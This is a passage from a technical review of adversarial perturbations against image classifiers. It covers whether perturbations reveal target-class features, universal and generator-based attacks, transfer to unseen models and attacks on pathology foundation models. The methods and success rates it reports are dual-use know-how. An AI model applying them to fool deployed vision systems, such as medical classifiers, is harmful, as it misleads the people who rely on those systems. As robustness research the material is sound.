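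The researchers chose similar classes for their published targeted examples. The 2022 paper shows a Siamese cat altered to be classified as a "tiger". With averaging, the cat's fur and blue eyes turned orange and its stripes became more prominent. The follow-up adds a hen altered to be classified as a "cock", with a larger and redder crest, brighter feathers and a green patch below the head. The researchers found it hard to get comparable results for distant pairs, such as a cat and a car or a car and a snake, and suggested that the networks' different features cancel out in the average.

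The linear formula makes this plausible. Subtracting the hen's template from the cock's would leave only a few traits, as with the two breeds of sled dog. Those traits have fixed places on the body, whereas a cat has no corresponding place for a car's wheels.

Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks fit the same explanation. They chose target labels far in meaning from the true ones. Their perturbations produced the target label on the network used to create them, but another network gave that label in only 0% to 4% of cases. This doesn't test the role of similarity directly, because they did not also test a matching set of target labels close in meaning to the true ones.

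There is much more evidence for masking in untargeted attacks than for generation in targeted attacks. The evidence for masking includes 200 photographs, a test with human viewers and measurements on several networks, while the evidence for generation is mainly two pictures of closely related animals.

The way these pictures were made also makes the target class easier to see. They show the original photograph plus the perturbation, which is magnified until its largest value is half the full brightness range. Most of what looks like a tiger, including the face, ears and pose, comes from the original cat. The colour changes do match a tiger, but this picture doesn't show whether the perturbation alone would look like one.

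### Does averaging uncover the object or assemble it?

Menn and colleagues conclude that recognisable features are inherent in adversarial perturbations. However, an average of perturbations can show a pattern that none of the individual perturbations shows. If ten perturbations each darken a different tenth of a car, none of them looks like a car, but their average is a complete car at a tenth of the strength.

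Liu and colleagues compared the input gradients of their five networks on 100 photographs. The average cosine similarity between two networks was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were almost at right angles. This suggests that the individual perturbations may have little in common.

Take 270 perturbations of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of 0.02. Relative to a single perturbation, the squared length of their average is

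0.02 + (1 − 0.02)/270 = 0.0200 + 0.0036 = 0.0236.

The first term is the part that the perturbations have in common, and the second is what remains of their differences. Measured by squared length, the common part makes up only 2% of a typical single perturbation but 85% of the average. This is only an illustration, because Liu and colleagues compared gradients rather than finished attacks, and 270 networks from one collection probably include closely related ones with more in common. Still, it shows how a pattern can be present in the single perturbations and be far too weak to see.

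The evidence is mixed on whether that weak common part is what fools the network. Menn and colleagues mainly argue that the averaged perturbations remain effective attacks, and on unseen networks they clearly work better than the unaveraged ones. In the table, however, ResNet-50's own unreadable perturbation reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the averaged perturbation of the same size left it at 13%. The other two attacks had the same order. On the network it came from, much of the unreadable perturbation's strength probably lies in the parts that averaging removes.

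The attack test also used a noisier pattern than the pictures show. Taking the sign of every value raises a faint background to full strength, as it did with the border around the 3s and 7s. Menn and colleagues dealt with this partly by deleting the weaker values from the averages. ResNet-50 still labelled a wallet "mailbag" after this change, which is a useful example but doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

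The random noise added to the photographs could itself have created the recognisable features. This is plausible because averaging gradients over noisy copies gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. Kaur and colleagues found that classifiers built by randomized smoothing, which label an image based on predictions for many noisy copies of it, also have gradients that resemble the target class.

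The 2023 follow-up answers this objection by averaging perturbations over the networks with no added noise. The source objects remained visible, so the added noise does not cause the masking effect. They were less distinct, as expected with a tenth as many perturbations. This run doesn't rule out that averaging over networks assembles the object, because it also used that averaging.

Menn and colleagues also tried the reverse, averaging over 1,000 noisy copies of each image with only one network. They report a faint checkerboard, which became more obvious with heavier noise, and suspect a link to checkerboard artefacts known from other work on neural networks. Averaging this many copies might have revealed the whole object if every perturbation contained it under random noise, but it would not remove any quirks of the network that repeat from copy to copy.

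The best evidence that single perturbations contain readable features comes from MNIST, where a test network recognised the original digit in 18%, 46% and 17% of single-network perturbations from the three attacks. Guessing would give 10%. Averaging did not help for Carlini and Wagner's attack, where the score went from 46% to 44%.

The group's results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, looked more like those on ImageNet. Recognition rose from 9–10% for single perturbations to 63%, 46% and 21% for averaged ones. These scores need some caution because the CIFAR-10 test networks tended to label pure random noise "cat" or "bird". A network that gives every noisy picture the same label would score 10% on a balanced set. This may fully explain the single-perturbation scores, but it can't explain the 63%.

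On photographs, averaging probably both strengthens a weak pattern that the networks share and joins fragments into a more complete object than any single network's perturbation contains. A more direct test would subtract from one network's perturbation whatever it shares with the average of the other networks' perturbations, then check whether the remainder still fools that network.

### Vision transformers

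Nobody seems to have repeated the 270-network experiment on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another using a mechanism called attention. Some indirect evidence comes from *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), which compared a convolutional ResNet with DeiT, a vision transformer, using targeted noise confined to one part of the image. When the noise was optimised for a single image, the researchers could not recognise the target in either network's pattern. They concluded that the attack algorithm mattered more than the architecture.

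More recent work suggests that the patterns may differ in scale. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered attacked CIFAR-10 images and found that attacks on three transformers worked mainly through low and middle frequencies, which are broad and medium-sized variations rather than fine grain. Such perturbations could look smoother than those of convolutional networks, though they need not resemble any object.

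Averaging might also need more networks. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a small vision transformer produced perturbations that were more specific to the model than those from the two convolutional networks tested with it, though the attack was an unusual kind. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) attributes the varied gradients of vision transformers to differences in their architecture.

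In the calculation above, the common part outweighs the leftover differences once the number of networks exceeds roughly one divided by the average cosine. That is about 50 networks for a cosine of 0.02 and about 200 for 0.005.

Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the strongest patterns in a table of numbers, is an alternative to plain averaging for finding what networks share. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also starts from the problem of widely differing gradients, and uses this method to extract their main common directions. The purpose is to make attacks work on other models, but the method could also give clearer pictures from fewer networks.

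Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give another reason why a targeted perturbation may not look like its target. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output, which forced the network to fit ten classes into as few as two dimensions. The directions that represent the classes then overlap, so pushing the image towards one class also moves it towards or away from others. When an attack made the network classify a truck as a "car", the perturbation also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship".

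Stevinson and colleagues predicted these side effects from the overlaps in the final layer and compared their predictions with the actual effects on all classes except the source and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, where each class had room for its own direction. The truck example therefore shows what happens in a network with too few dimensions for its classes. A network with more dimensions may produce a purer mixture of source and target.

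They also found that transformers trained from different random starting points arranged the classes in similar ways, with look-alikes such as cats and dogs close together. This would help the features of similar pairs remain after averaging. But when they started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the arrangement of the classes varied randomly from run to run. The changes that turn one class into another may therefore be less consistent across more accurate networks, at least in the final layer.

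## What appears when one perturbation must work on many images?

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most of the images an attacker adds it to. The attacker computes it once from a set of training images and can then add it to any new photograph. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) require that its norm stay within the perturbation budget and that it change the classifier's label for at least a chosen share of natural images. In the targeted version, most images must receive the target label.

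A universal perturbation can't be a faint negative of the source object, because that object differs from image to image. The masking effect should therefore mostly disappear. If a universal perturbation shows an object at all, the generation effect is the most likely cause.

In a linear classifier, adding a pattern v to an image changes the logit of class k by w_k · v, whatever the image. A universal perturbation therefore has the same effect as changing the constants b_k. It can only make some classes more likely and others less likely for every image.

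### Averaging over images

The algorithm that Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) used in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* starts from a perturbation of zero and repeats four steps 1,000 times:

1. Pick 32 photographs at random and add the current perturbation to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each photograph and average the 32 gradients.
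3. Change the perturbation along this average, using Adam, a standard optimiser that also takes recent gradients into account.
4. Rescale the perturbation to the budget, here an L-infinity norm of 10 levels out of 255.

Unlike the usual L-infinity projection, the last step multiplies the whole pattern by one number, so it keeps the pattern's shape.

Averaging gradients over many photographs reduces the part peculiar to each one, just as averaging over networks does for the part peculiar to each network. If the peculiar part of each gradient is ten times as long as the shared part, it is still about 1.8 times as long in an average of 32 gradients, but only about 0.06 times as long in an average of the 32,000 gradients from all 1,000 steps. These figures are only a rough guide, because the gradients change as the perturbation grows.

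For a linear classifier, a targeted attack on a single photograph adds the target's template and subtracts mostly the template of the true class. If the photographs come evenly from 1,000 classes, the average perturbation still contains the target's template with a weight of about +1, but each of the other templates has a weight of only about −0.001.

For an untargeted attack, the same average is the sum, over all classes k, of w_k times the amount by which the classifier's average probability for k exceeds the share of photographs that belong to k. Training with cross-entropy adjusts each constant b_k until these two numbers are equal on the training images, unless regularisation prevents it. The sum is then zero, so an untargeted universal attack on a linear classifier starts with no direction. However, once a random batch pushes one class's average probability slightly above its share,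 the next step adds more of that class's template, which raises its probability further and can make that class the attack's target.

### Untargeted textures and dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm goes through the training images one at a time instead of averaging gradients. If the current perturbation does not yet change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that takes the image to a decision boundary, adds it to the perturbation and projects the result back to within the size limit. It repeats these passes through the images until enough labels have changed.

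With 10,000 training images and an L-infinity budget of 10, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, they still changed more than 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. Under an L2 budget of 2,000, a universal perturbation changed about 85% of labels on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, while random noise of the same size changed 10%.

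The researchers also added up separate perturbations for all the training images and scaled the sum to the same size as the universal perturbation. The sum changed far fewer labels. One likely reason is that each separate perturbation starts from a clean photograph, whereas the universal algorithm tests the pattern it has built so far on each image.

In the published pictures, the universal perturbations are regular textures covering the whole image. Five perturbations computed for GoogLeNet from the same images in different orders look alike, but the cosine similarity between any two of them is at most 0.1. Patterns that look alike can have a low cosine similarity because it compares them pixel by pixel. For example, a striped pattern shifted sideways by a quarter of its period looks the same but has a similarity of zero with the original.

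The wrong labels were also very unevenly spread. For each class, the researchers drew an arrow from the class to the wrong label that GoogLeNet gave most of its images. The arrows formed separate groups, and within each group most of them pointed to a single label, which nobody had chosen.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so the same small change can move many photographs into them. The feedback described above could also contribute, because once the perturbation contains some features of one class, that class's boundary is probably the nearest for many of the remaining photographs. Changing the order of the training images should change the dominant labels if feedback matters most, but not if the size of the regions does.

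Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* that these textures don't look like objects because an untargeted universal perturbation sends images to random labels, so it never has to build up the features of any one class. They therefore expect recognisable features when a perturbation has to move many images to a fixed target. Dominant labels are not random, though, so a better explanation may be that the texture mixes features of several of them.

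### Which part of the sum does the network respond to?

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the image and the perturbation each contribute to a network's output. They gave the network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded all 1,000 logits for each. They computed the Pearson correlation between the logits of the sum and those of each part. The correlation is 1 if two lists rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

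They first tried the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, adding the two in each pair together. In 445 cases, VGG19 gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs. In 96% of these cases, the label was that of the photograph with the higher correlation.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues then compared the four kinds of attack on several photographs. The table gives three examples from their *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*. Each cell lists the sum's correlation with the image, then its correlation with the perturbation. The target was "sea lion" for the first two photographs and "fig" for the third.

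| Added to the image | Lorikeet, VGG19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Untargeted, image-specific | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |
| Targeted, image-specific | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Untargeted, universal | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Targeted, universal | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |

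When a universal perturbation is added to a photograph, the logits depend almost entirely on the perturbation, especially if the attack is targeted. With an image-specific perturbation, the logits still depend mostly on the photograph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that "images behave like noise" to them, while an image-specific perturbation forms the features of another class only in combination with its image.

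Correlations around 0.9 mean that many other logits agree besides the target's, which the attack makes extremely large. If the other 999 logits were unrelated and the target's logit lay 20 standard deviations above them in both lists, the correlation would be only about 0.29.

The results for image-specific perturbations are harder to interpret. The untargeted attacks changed "lorikeet" to "macaw", "space shuttle" to "airliner" and "water tower" to "beacon". These are similar classes, so they can swap places at the top of the list while nearly all the other logits stay the same. One would therefore expect a high correlation with the image, whatever the perturbation contains.

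The targeted attacks in the table also differ greatly in strength. The universal perturbations gave the target a probability of at least 99.99%, while the image-specific ones reached only 7% to 12%. A stronger image-specific attack would probably lower the correlation with the photograph further. The table is therefore good evidence that universal perturbations work without the image, but weaker evidence that image-specific ones need it.

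Universal perturbations fail on some photographs. VGG19 still labeled one picture "pineapple" with 99.9% confidence after Zhang and colleagues added the sea lion perturbation, and the correlation was 0.85 with the photograph and 0.28 with the perturbation. The same photograph also dominated when they added a picture of a jeep to it. They infer that some photographs have features strong enough to outweigh a universal perturbation.

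### Sea lions from unrelated photographs

Zhang and colleagues report sea lion-like patterns in the "sea lion" perturbations for five networks, though they say one has to look closely. They also visualized perturbations for seven other targets, including a barometer, a combination lock and a rock python, and saw patterns related to the target in most of them. These are the researchers' own impressions, and they knew the target each time.

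If images are only background noise to the perturbation, it should hardly matter which photographs the attacker trains on. The researchers therefore replaced ImageNet with three other collections: COCO, which contains everyday scenes with several objects, Pascal VOC, which is similar, and Places365, which consists of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. They measured the targeted success rate on ImageNet photographs and averaged it over eight targets:

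| Training images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The averages are close, but the success rates for an individual target can differ. For "fig" on VGG19, the rate was 74.4% with ImageNet photographs, 51.6% with COCO and 24.3% with Places365.

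The choice of training images also matters when there are few of them. With only ten, a perturbation for VGG16 had a targeted success rate of 66.0% if the images came from ImageNet and 0.7% if they came from Places365. With 100 images the rates were 78.7% and 53.1%, and with 1,000 they were 81.6% and 81.7%. This is consistent with averaging, since each scene in a small sample has a large influence on the result.

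The replacement images have to be photographs. Zhang and colleagues also trained "sea lion" perturbations for VGG19 on plain white images and on Gaussian noise, and neither perturbation worked. The one trained on noise had a targeted success rate of 0.0%. It looked striped, and when the network was given the perturbation alone, its highest logit was for "zebra".

The perturbation trained on white images looked similar to the successful ones, and when the network received it alone, the highest logit was "sea lion". But when added to real photographs, it made the network classify only 0.1% of them as sea lions. A perturbation can therefore be recognizable as its target to both people and the network and still rarely work as an attack.

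This result also complicates the explanation based on averaging. The sea lion features appeared even though the white images were all identical, which left the algorithm nothing to average over. In effect, it computed an image-specific perturbation for a blank picture. Training on many photographs may therefore matter less for producing the target's features than for making them strong enough to persist on top of other objects. In an image-specific perturbation, the object in the photograph may be what usually hides these features, because it gives the attack many small features to exploit.

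### Moving one class to one target

Akhtar and colleagues compute perturbations that fall between the image-specific and universal cases. Each one must make a network label photographs of one source class as a chosen target class, such as airships as "school bus" or ostriches as "zebra". At each step, the algorithm takes half of its photographs from the source class and half from other classes. It averages the gradient that moves the first half towards the target with the gradient that keeps the second half correctly labelled.

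The experiments covered ten pairs of classes with an L-infinity budget of 15. On photographs the algorithm had not used, the average targeted success rate was 80.6% for VGG-16, 79.6% for ResNet-50, 71.0% for Inception-V3 and 86.4% for MobileNet-V2. Each pair had only 50 test photographs, so one photograph changes that pair's rate by two percentage points.

On VGG-16, the perturbations also gave the target label to 29.9% of photographs from other classes, although the algorithm was designed to prevent this. So even a perturbation made to relabel ostriches as zebras is partly a general "zebra" pattern. On a face recognition network, the same method changed one person's identity to another's with a success rate of 81.6%, and gave the target identity to only 1.9% of other people's photographs. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that this is because faces fill most of each picture, leaving little background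 to influence the perturbation.

The clearest target features appeared when the perturbation's size was unlimited and the attack ran until it succeeded on every test photograph. These perturbations contained repeated features of the target, such as ostrich-like shapes in one that caused photographs of German shepherds to be classified as ostriches. Repeated runs gave different patterns, but the target's characteristic features remained.

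Removing the limit on each pixel lets the attack concentrate its changes into strong local marks, which are easier to recognise than a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The perturbation need not be larger overall. An L-infinity limit of 15 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels already allows an L2 norm of about 5,820, and on MobileNet-V2 many perturbations made without the limit moved 95% of a class with a smaller norm.

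Akhtar and colleagues used VGG-16 for these pictures because it gave clearer target patterns, according to the supplement to their 2019 paper. They write that the effect also occurs in other models, but that the regularities are harder to see in more complex ones. The published examples are therefore probably clearer than those from a randomly chosen network would be.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that the target's features were more pronounced the less alike the source and target classes were. Menn and colleagues found the opposite when they averaged over many networks, but both findings can be right. Moving a class to a distant target requires adding more of the target's features, since the source has few of them. With only one network, there are also no differences between networks to blur those features.

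Jalwana and colleagues extended the method to produce pictures that explain a classifier. They dropped the source class and computed a single perturbation to move 256 random photographs to the target class. They gave extra weight to one photograph, called the seed, and changing the seed changed the picture. For VGG-16, the pictures contained well-defined shapes that the researchers could match to the target labels, even though the 2021 version of the experiment used no photographs of the target class.

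These pictures look cleaner than ordinary perturbations because the algorithm includes an extra selection step. Every 50 rounds, the algorithm feeds the perturbation alone through the network's convolutional layers and finds the regions that activate them most. It multiplies the perturbation by five in those regions, deletes it everywhere else and resumes the attack. The researchers also chose the success threshold based on how clear the final patterns looked.

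Jalwana and colleagues argue that their pictures weaken the claim that ordinary networks see the world differently from people. The filter uses only the network's own responses, so it does not add shapes from another source, and some structure was visible in their "nail" example before filtering. But the filter removes much of the perturbation to show the rest. The pictures are good evidence that VGG-16 responds to recognisable features of a class, but they don't show that it relies only on such features, or that an ordinary attack mainly uses them.

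### Does a generator draw part of the picture?

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, had already published targeted universal perturbations that resemble their targets. They used a second neural network, called a generator, to produce each perturbation rather than adjusting its pixels directly. They fed the generator a fixed random pattern, scaled its output to the budget and added the result to photographs, training the generator's weights until the attacked classifier gave the target label.

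On Inception-v3 with a budget of 10, the targeted success rate was 74.1% for "soccer ball", 63.6% for "knot" and 61.8% for "finch", and averaged 52.0% over ten randomly chosen targets. Poursaeed and colleagues report that the perturbations contain patterns resembling the target class.

Some of this structure could come from the generator rather than the classifier under attack. The generator builds its output by applying the same filters across the whole image, so it can produce smooth shapes and repeated textures more easily than unrelated values at every pixel.

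Akhtar and colleagues argue that the classifier may be responsible, because their method produces target features without a generator. But their clearest pictures come from perturbations with no size limit, while Poursaeed and colleagues limited theirs. The sea lion patterns are better evidence, since Zhang and colleagues worked without a generator too and used the same budget of 10. Their method was also at least as effective. When trained on ImageNet, it had success rates of 77.9%, 67.8% and 73.2% for the same three targets on Inception-v3.

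Target features can therefore appear without a generator, although a generator may make them smoother or easier to recognise. Measuring that effect would require computing perturbations with and without a generator for the same network, target and budget, then asking people who don't know the target to identify it from each perturbation.

Success rates vary widely between generators, so they don't settle the matter alone. The earlier generator from Hayes and Danezis's *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) succeeded only 10% to 15% of the time when Akhtar and colleagues applied it to their pairs of classes. Their improved version of it reached 62.6% on VGG-16, still well below the 80.6% of their own method. A later generator, built for transfer, averaged 66.57% over ten targets in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*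 (2020).

One of the untargeted perturbations from Poursaeed and colleagues also contains a recognisable object. With an L2 budget of 2,000 on VGG-16, a bird-like pattern appeared in the top left corner, although the attack had no target class. They suggest that turning images into birds fooled the classifier on the most images. If so, the pattern would be a visible form of a dominant label. Under an L-infinity budget, the perturbation spread over the whole image instead.

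An L2 budget allows strong local marks, so the norm is a plausible reason for the difference. But the researchers also used a different type of generator for each norm, and the two pictures come from different classifiers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the norm.

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators that produce a separate perturbation for each input photograph. The targeted perturbations had features of both the target and the photograph, and their average success rate was 89.1%. Because the generator was trained on many photographs, it could learn target features that work on most of them and include those features in each perturbation.

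### Pathology models in 2025

Most of these pictures come from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2018. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked much newer vision transformers, trained on very large collections of tissue images for use in many diagnostic tasks. A linear classifier on top of each transformer sorted images of colorectal tissue into nine types.

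The study compared perturbations made for single images, for all images of one tissue type ("class-specific") and for images of every type. "Class-specific" refers to the source class, as all the attacks were untargeted. The main model, UNI2-h, was about 97% accurate before the attacks.

| Perturbation made for | Accuracy on the images used to make it | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| A single image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
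| One tissue type | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| All tissue types | 14.10% | 12.27% |

Perturbations that had to work on more images also worked better on new ones. The single-image perturbations always worked on their own images but had almost no effect on others, as one would expect if they depend on details of one image. The universal attack also used a different loss, so the number of images may not explain the whole difference. But training the universal attack on 100,000 images instead of 900 brought no significant improvement.

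On UNI2-h, the universal perturbation spread the probability fairly evenly over the wrong tissue types, with no dominant label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did find dominant labels, and the difference in objective is a likely reason. Wang and colleagues computed their perturbation without labels, by making the transformer's internal features for each attacked image as different as possible from those for the original. This objective rewards any change to the features and does not favour moving images into another class.

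The perturbation often looks like a grid. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' 14-by-14-pixel image patches, because the pattern lines up with the patch boundaries. A regular texture in a universal perturbation can therefore come from the network's architecture rather than from the features of any class.

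## What appears when the attack must work on unseen models or through a camera?

An attacker without access to a model's weights can compute a perturbation on another model, called the substitute, and hope that it transfers. On ImageNet, an untargeted perturbation transfers if the unseen model scores any of the 999 wrong classes above the true class, while a targeted perturbation must make it score the target above all 999 other classes.

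Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, counted both kinds of success for the same perturbations. The target was "sea lion", the L-infinity budget was 10 levels out of 255, and the test used 50,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Computed on | Tested on | Any wrong label | "Sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 95.30% | 83.54% |
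| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 90.13% | 38.59% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 35.15% | 0.14% |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 | 91.14% | 80.47% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 83.90% | 29.81% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 83.24% | 24.81% |

Perturbations made using VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 35% of the photographs, but ResNet-152 labeled only about one in 700 as a sea lion, the target class. Any disturbance can push a borderline photograph over its nearest decision boundary, so an error on an unseen model is weak evidence that the target's features affected that model. When the perturbations were made using ResNet-152 instead, VGG-16 labeled almost 30% of the photographs as sea lions. The similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it can't be the only factor in whether a targeted attack transfers.

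The averaging experiments on single photographs suggested one cause, which is that networks agree more about what to remove from an image than about what to add. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, express the problem as an upper limit on how often a targeted attack fails. Leaving out a small sampling term, the limit is:

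failures on the unseen model ≤ failures on the substitute + largest disagreement between any two good classifiers

If an unseen model doesn't give an attacked image the target label, then either the substitute model used to compute the attack doesn't either, or the two models disagree on that image. Computing the attack on a single network makes failures on the substitute rare but does nothing to reduce disagreement between the models.

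### Generators that imitate the target class

Classifiers trained on the same photographs should at least respond similarly to features that most members of a class share, so attacks built to transfer to unseen models should show more of the target class.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, train a generator that takes a photograph and returns an altered version, which they smooth slightly and clip to the budget. A fixed classifier processes the altered photographs and real photographs of the target class, and softmax turns its outputs into probabilities, p for an altered photograph and q for a real one. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(j) · log(p(j)/q(j)), and the same quantity with p and q swapped. Both are zero only if p and q are identical. If the target is "fire truck", the generator therefore has to reproduce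 the whole list of outputs that real fire trucks produce, rather than just a high score for "fire truck".

The altered photographs must also match the target after the researchers rotate, crop, mirror or recolour the originals. Another term makes the similarities among altered photographs resemble those among real target photographs. The method does not need class boundaries. With features from MoCo, a network trained without labels, it transferred better than two older generators that relied on a classifier trained with labels.

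Yang and colleagues instead use the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the target label. Their generator also takes the label as input, so it can serve many targets. They also report patterns of the target class in their perturbations, whether they trained the generator on ImageNet or on COCO. A visible pattern therefore doesn't require matching the target's whole distribution. However, both methods, like universal perturbations, must work on many photographs.

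Zhao and colleagues go after the disagreement directly. They train a generator against two substitutes, which keep learning to disagree about attacked images while still labelling clean ones correctly. The generator learns to make both output the target. The table compares targeted success rates for perturbations computed with ResNet-50, averaged over ten targets, with a budget of 16:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Four other networks |
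|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent on each photograph | 93.74% | 0.92% to 1.89% |
| Generator of Poursaeed and colleagues | 96.81% | 58.47% to 71.72% |
| Distribution-matching generator | 97.02% | 78.15% to 81.64% |
| Generator with two disagreeing substitutes | 98.33% | 92.41% to 94.39% |

All four attacks work on ResNet-50 and differ widely only on other networks. Zhao and colleagues also found that the last two methods caused errors of any kind at similar rates on unseen networks, but theirs produced the target label much more often, mainly because it made its two substitutes disagree. On VGG19, the targeted success rate was 71.3% with one fixed substitute, 76.9% with two trainable ones, and 92.4% when those two were made to disagree.

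Two networks can also rely on different parts of the same scene. Naseer and colleagues trained generators to target the class "snowmobile" on two versions of DenseNet, another convolutional network. The pictures emphasised the snowmobile's blades with DenseNet-121 and the pine trees in the background with DenseNet-169. So a network can treat a pattern of pine trees as a feature of the target, although a person looking for a snowmobile would probably miss it. Training on several related networks combines such clues, which raised the success rate on other networks.

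The snowmobile pictures show the generator's output before clipping. The actual attack can change each pixel value by at most 16 levels, so much of what is easy to see in these pictures never reaches the classifier.

Much of the transferable pattern may also be texture rather than shape. Naseer and colleagues tested perturbations from ResNet-50 on an ordinary VGG16 and on one trained on stylised photographs, which encourage a network to rely on shape. The average success rate was 78.8% on the ordinary network and 30.3% on the stylised one, but the drop depended on the target. Success fell from 94.9% to 68.7% for "hippopotamus" and from 91.5% to 15.2% for "fire truck". The stylised network was also less accurate on ordinary photographs (52% compared with 72%), so texture may not explain the whole difference.

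### Showing a classifier only the perturbation

Researchers can avoid relying on their own impressions of a perturbation by giving it alone to a classifier, as Zhang and colleagues did with universal perturbations. Yang and colleagues used a generator trained on Inception-v3 to make perturbations for 1,000 photographs. They then rescaled each perturbation from the range −16 to +16 to the range 0 to 255, which multiplied its contrast by about eight.

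When given the generator's patterns without the photographs, other networks assigned the target an average probability of 0.46 (DenseNet-201), 0.44 (Inception-v4) and 0.35 (ResNet-152). The average was below 0.01 for perturbations from an iterated attack on each photograph. The generator's patterns therefore contain evidence for the target that several networks can use.

Zhao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their own perturbations and on those of Naseer and colleagues. Their results are more informative when set beside the success rates for whole attacked images, which come from the same ten-class setting:

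| Computed on → tested on | Distribution matching: perturbation alone | Distribution matching: whole image | Two substitutes: perturbation alone | Two substitutes: whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 → DenseNet-121 | 9.36% | 48.29% | 28.18% | 80.47% |
| VGG19 → ResNet-50 | 10.58% | 47.07% | 17.62% | 81.44% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG19 | 19.44% | 61.75% | 42.53% | 93.02% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 16.20% | 69.60% | 31.56% | 95.22% |
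| ResNet-50 → VGG19 | 25.02% | 79.04% | 45.62% | 92.24% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 33.96% | 84.42% | 53.73% | 95.36% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so even 9% shows that some class information is present. The method that transfers better also produces more recognisable perturbations in every row, which supports the idea that shared target features help transfer.

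But the perturbation alone always produces the target label less often than the perturbed photograph does. When perturbations made using VGG19 are tested on ResNet-50, they get the target label 17.62% of the time alone and 81.44% of the time when added to the photographs. Removing the photograph would help if it were only an obstacle, so perhaps the generator uses parts of it to build the target. Consistent with this, Naseer and colleagues saw different patterns on different photographs for the same target.

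Contrast could also explain the gap. Stretching a perturbation gives it much higher contrast than it has in the attack and turns its flat areas mid-grey, which makes it unlike any training photograph. Recognition improved when Menn and colleagues halved the contrast of their averaged perturbations. Repeating the test at several contrast levels would show how many of the failures come from the stretching.

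Success in this test doesn't show that a person would recognise the target either. The networks all learned from ImageNet, so they may all respond to patterns that mean nothing to people.

### Searching attacked images for the target object

Wang, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, used an object detector, which locates objects as well as naming them, to look for the target class in attacked images. Their attack changes each photograph step by step, without a generator. At every step, it randomly removes about 35% of the connections in each substitute network, choosing only from those with small weights. The pruned copies still classify well, but their perturbations are almost at right angles to one another, so using many copies works much like averaging over networks.

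Targeted attacks that used three convolutional networks as substitutes succeeded on a fourth, unseen one 81.3% of the time on average. When all four networks served as substitutes, the targeted success rate on four vision transformers was between 32.9% and 37.4%.

The detector found at least one target object in more images from this attack than from earlier methods for varying the substitutes. The researchers lowered its confidence threshold to 0.1 to catch faint patterns, but it still found no target object in about 150 images. If the test covered the whole dataset of 1,000 images, the detector found the target in roughly 850.

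This count is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector reports the same classes in the clean photographs. It could do so fairly often at such a low threshold. The comparison between attack methods is more reliable, since the detector and threshold were the same for all of them.

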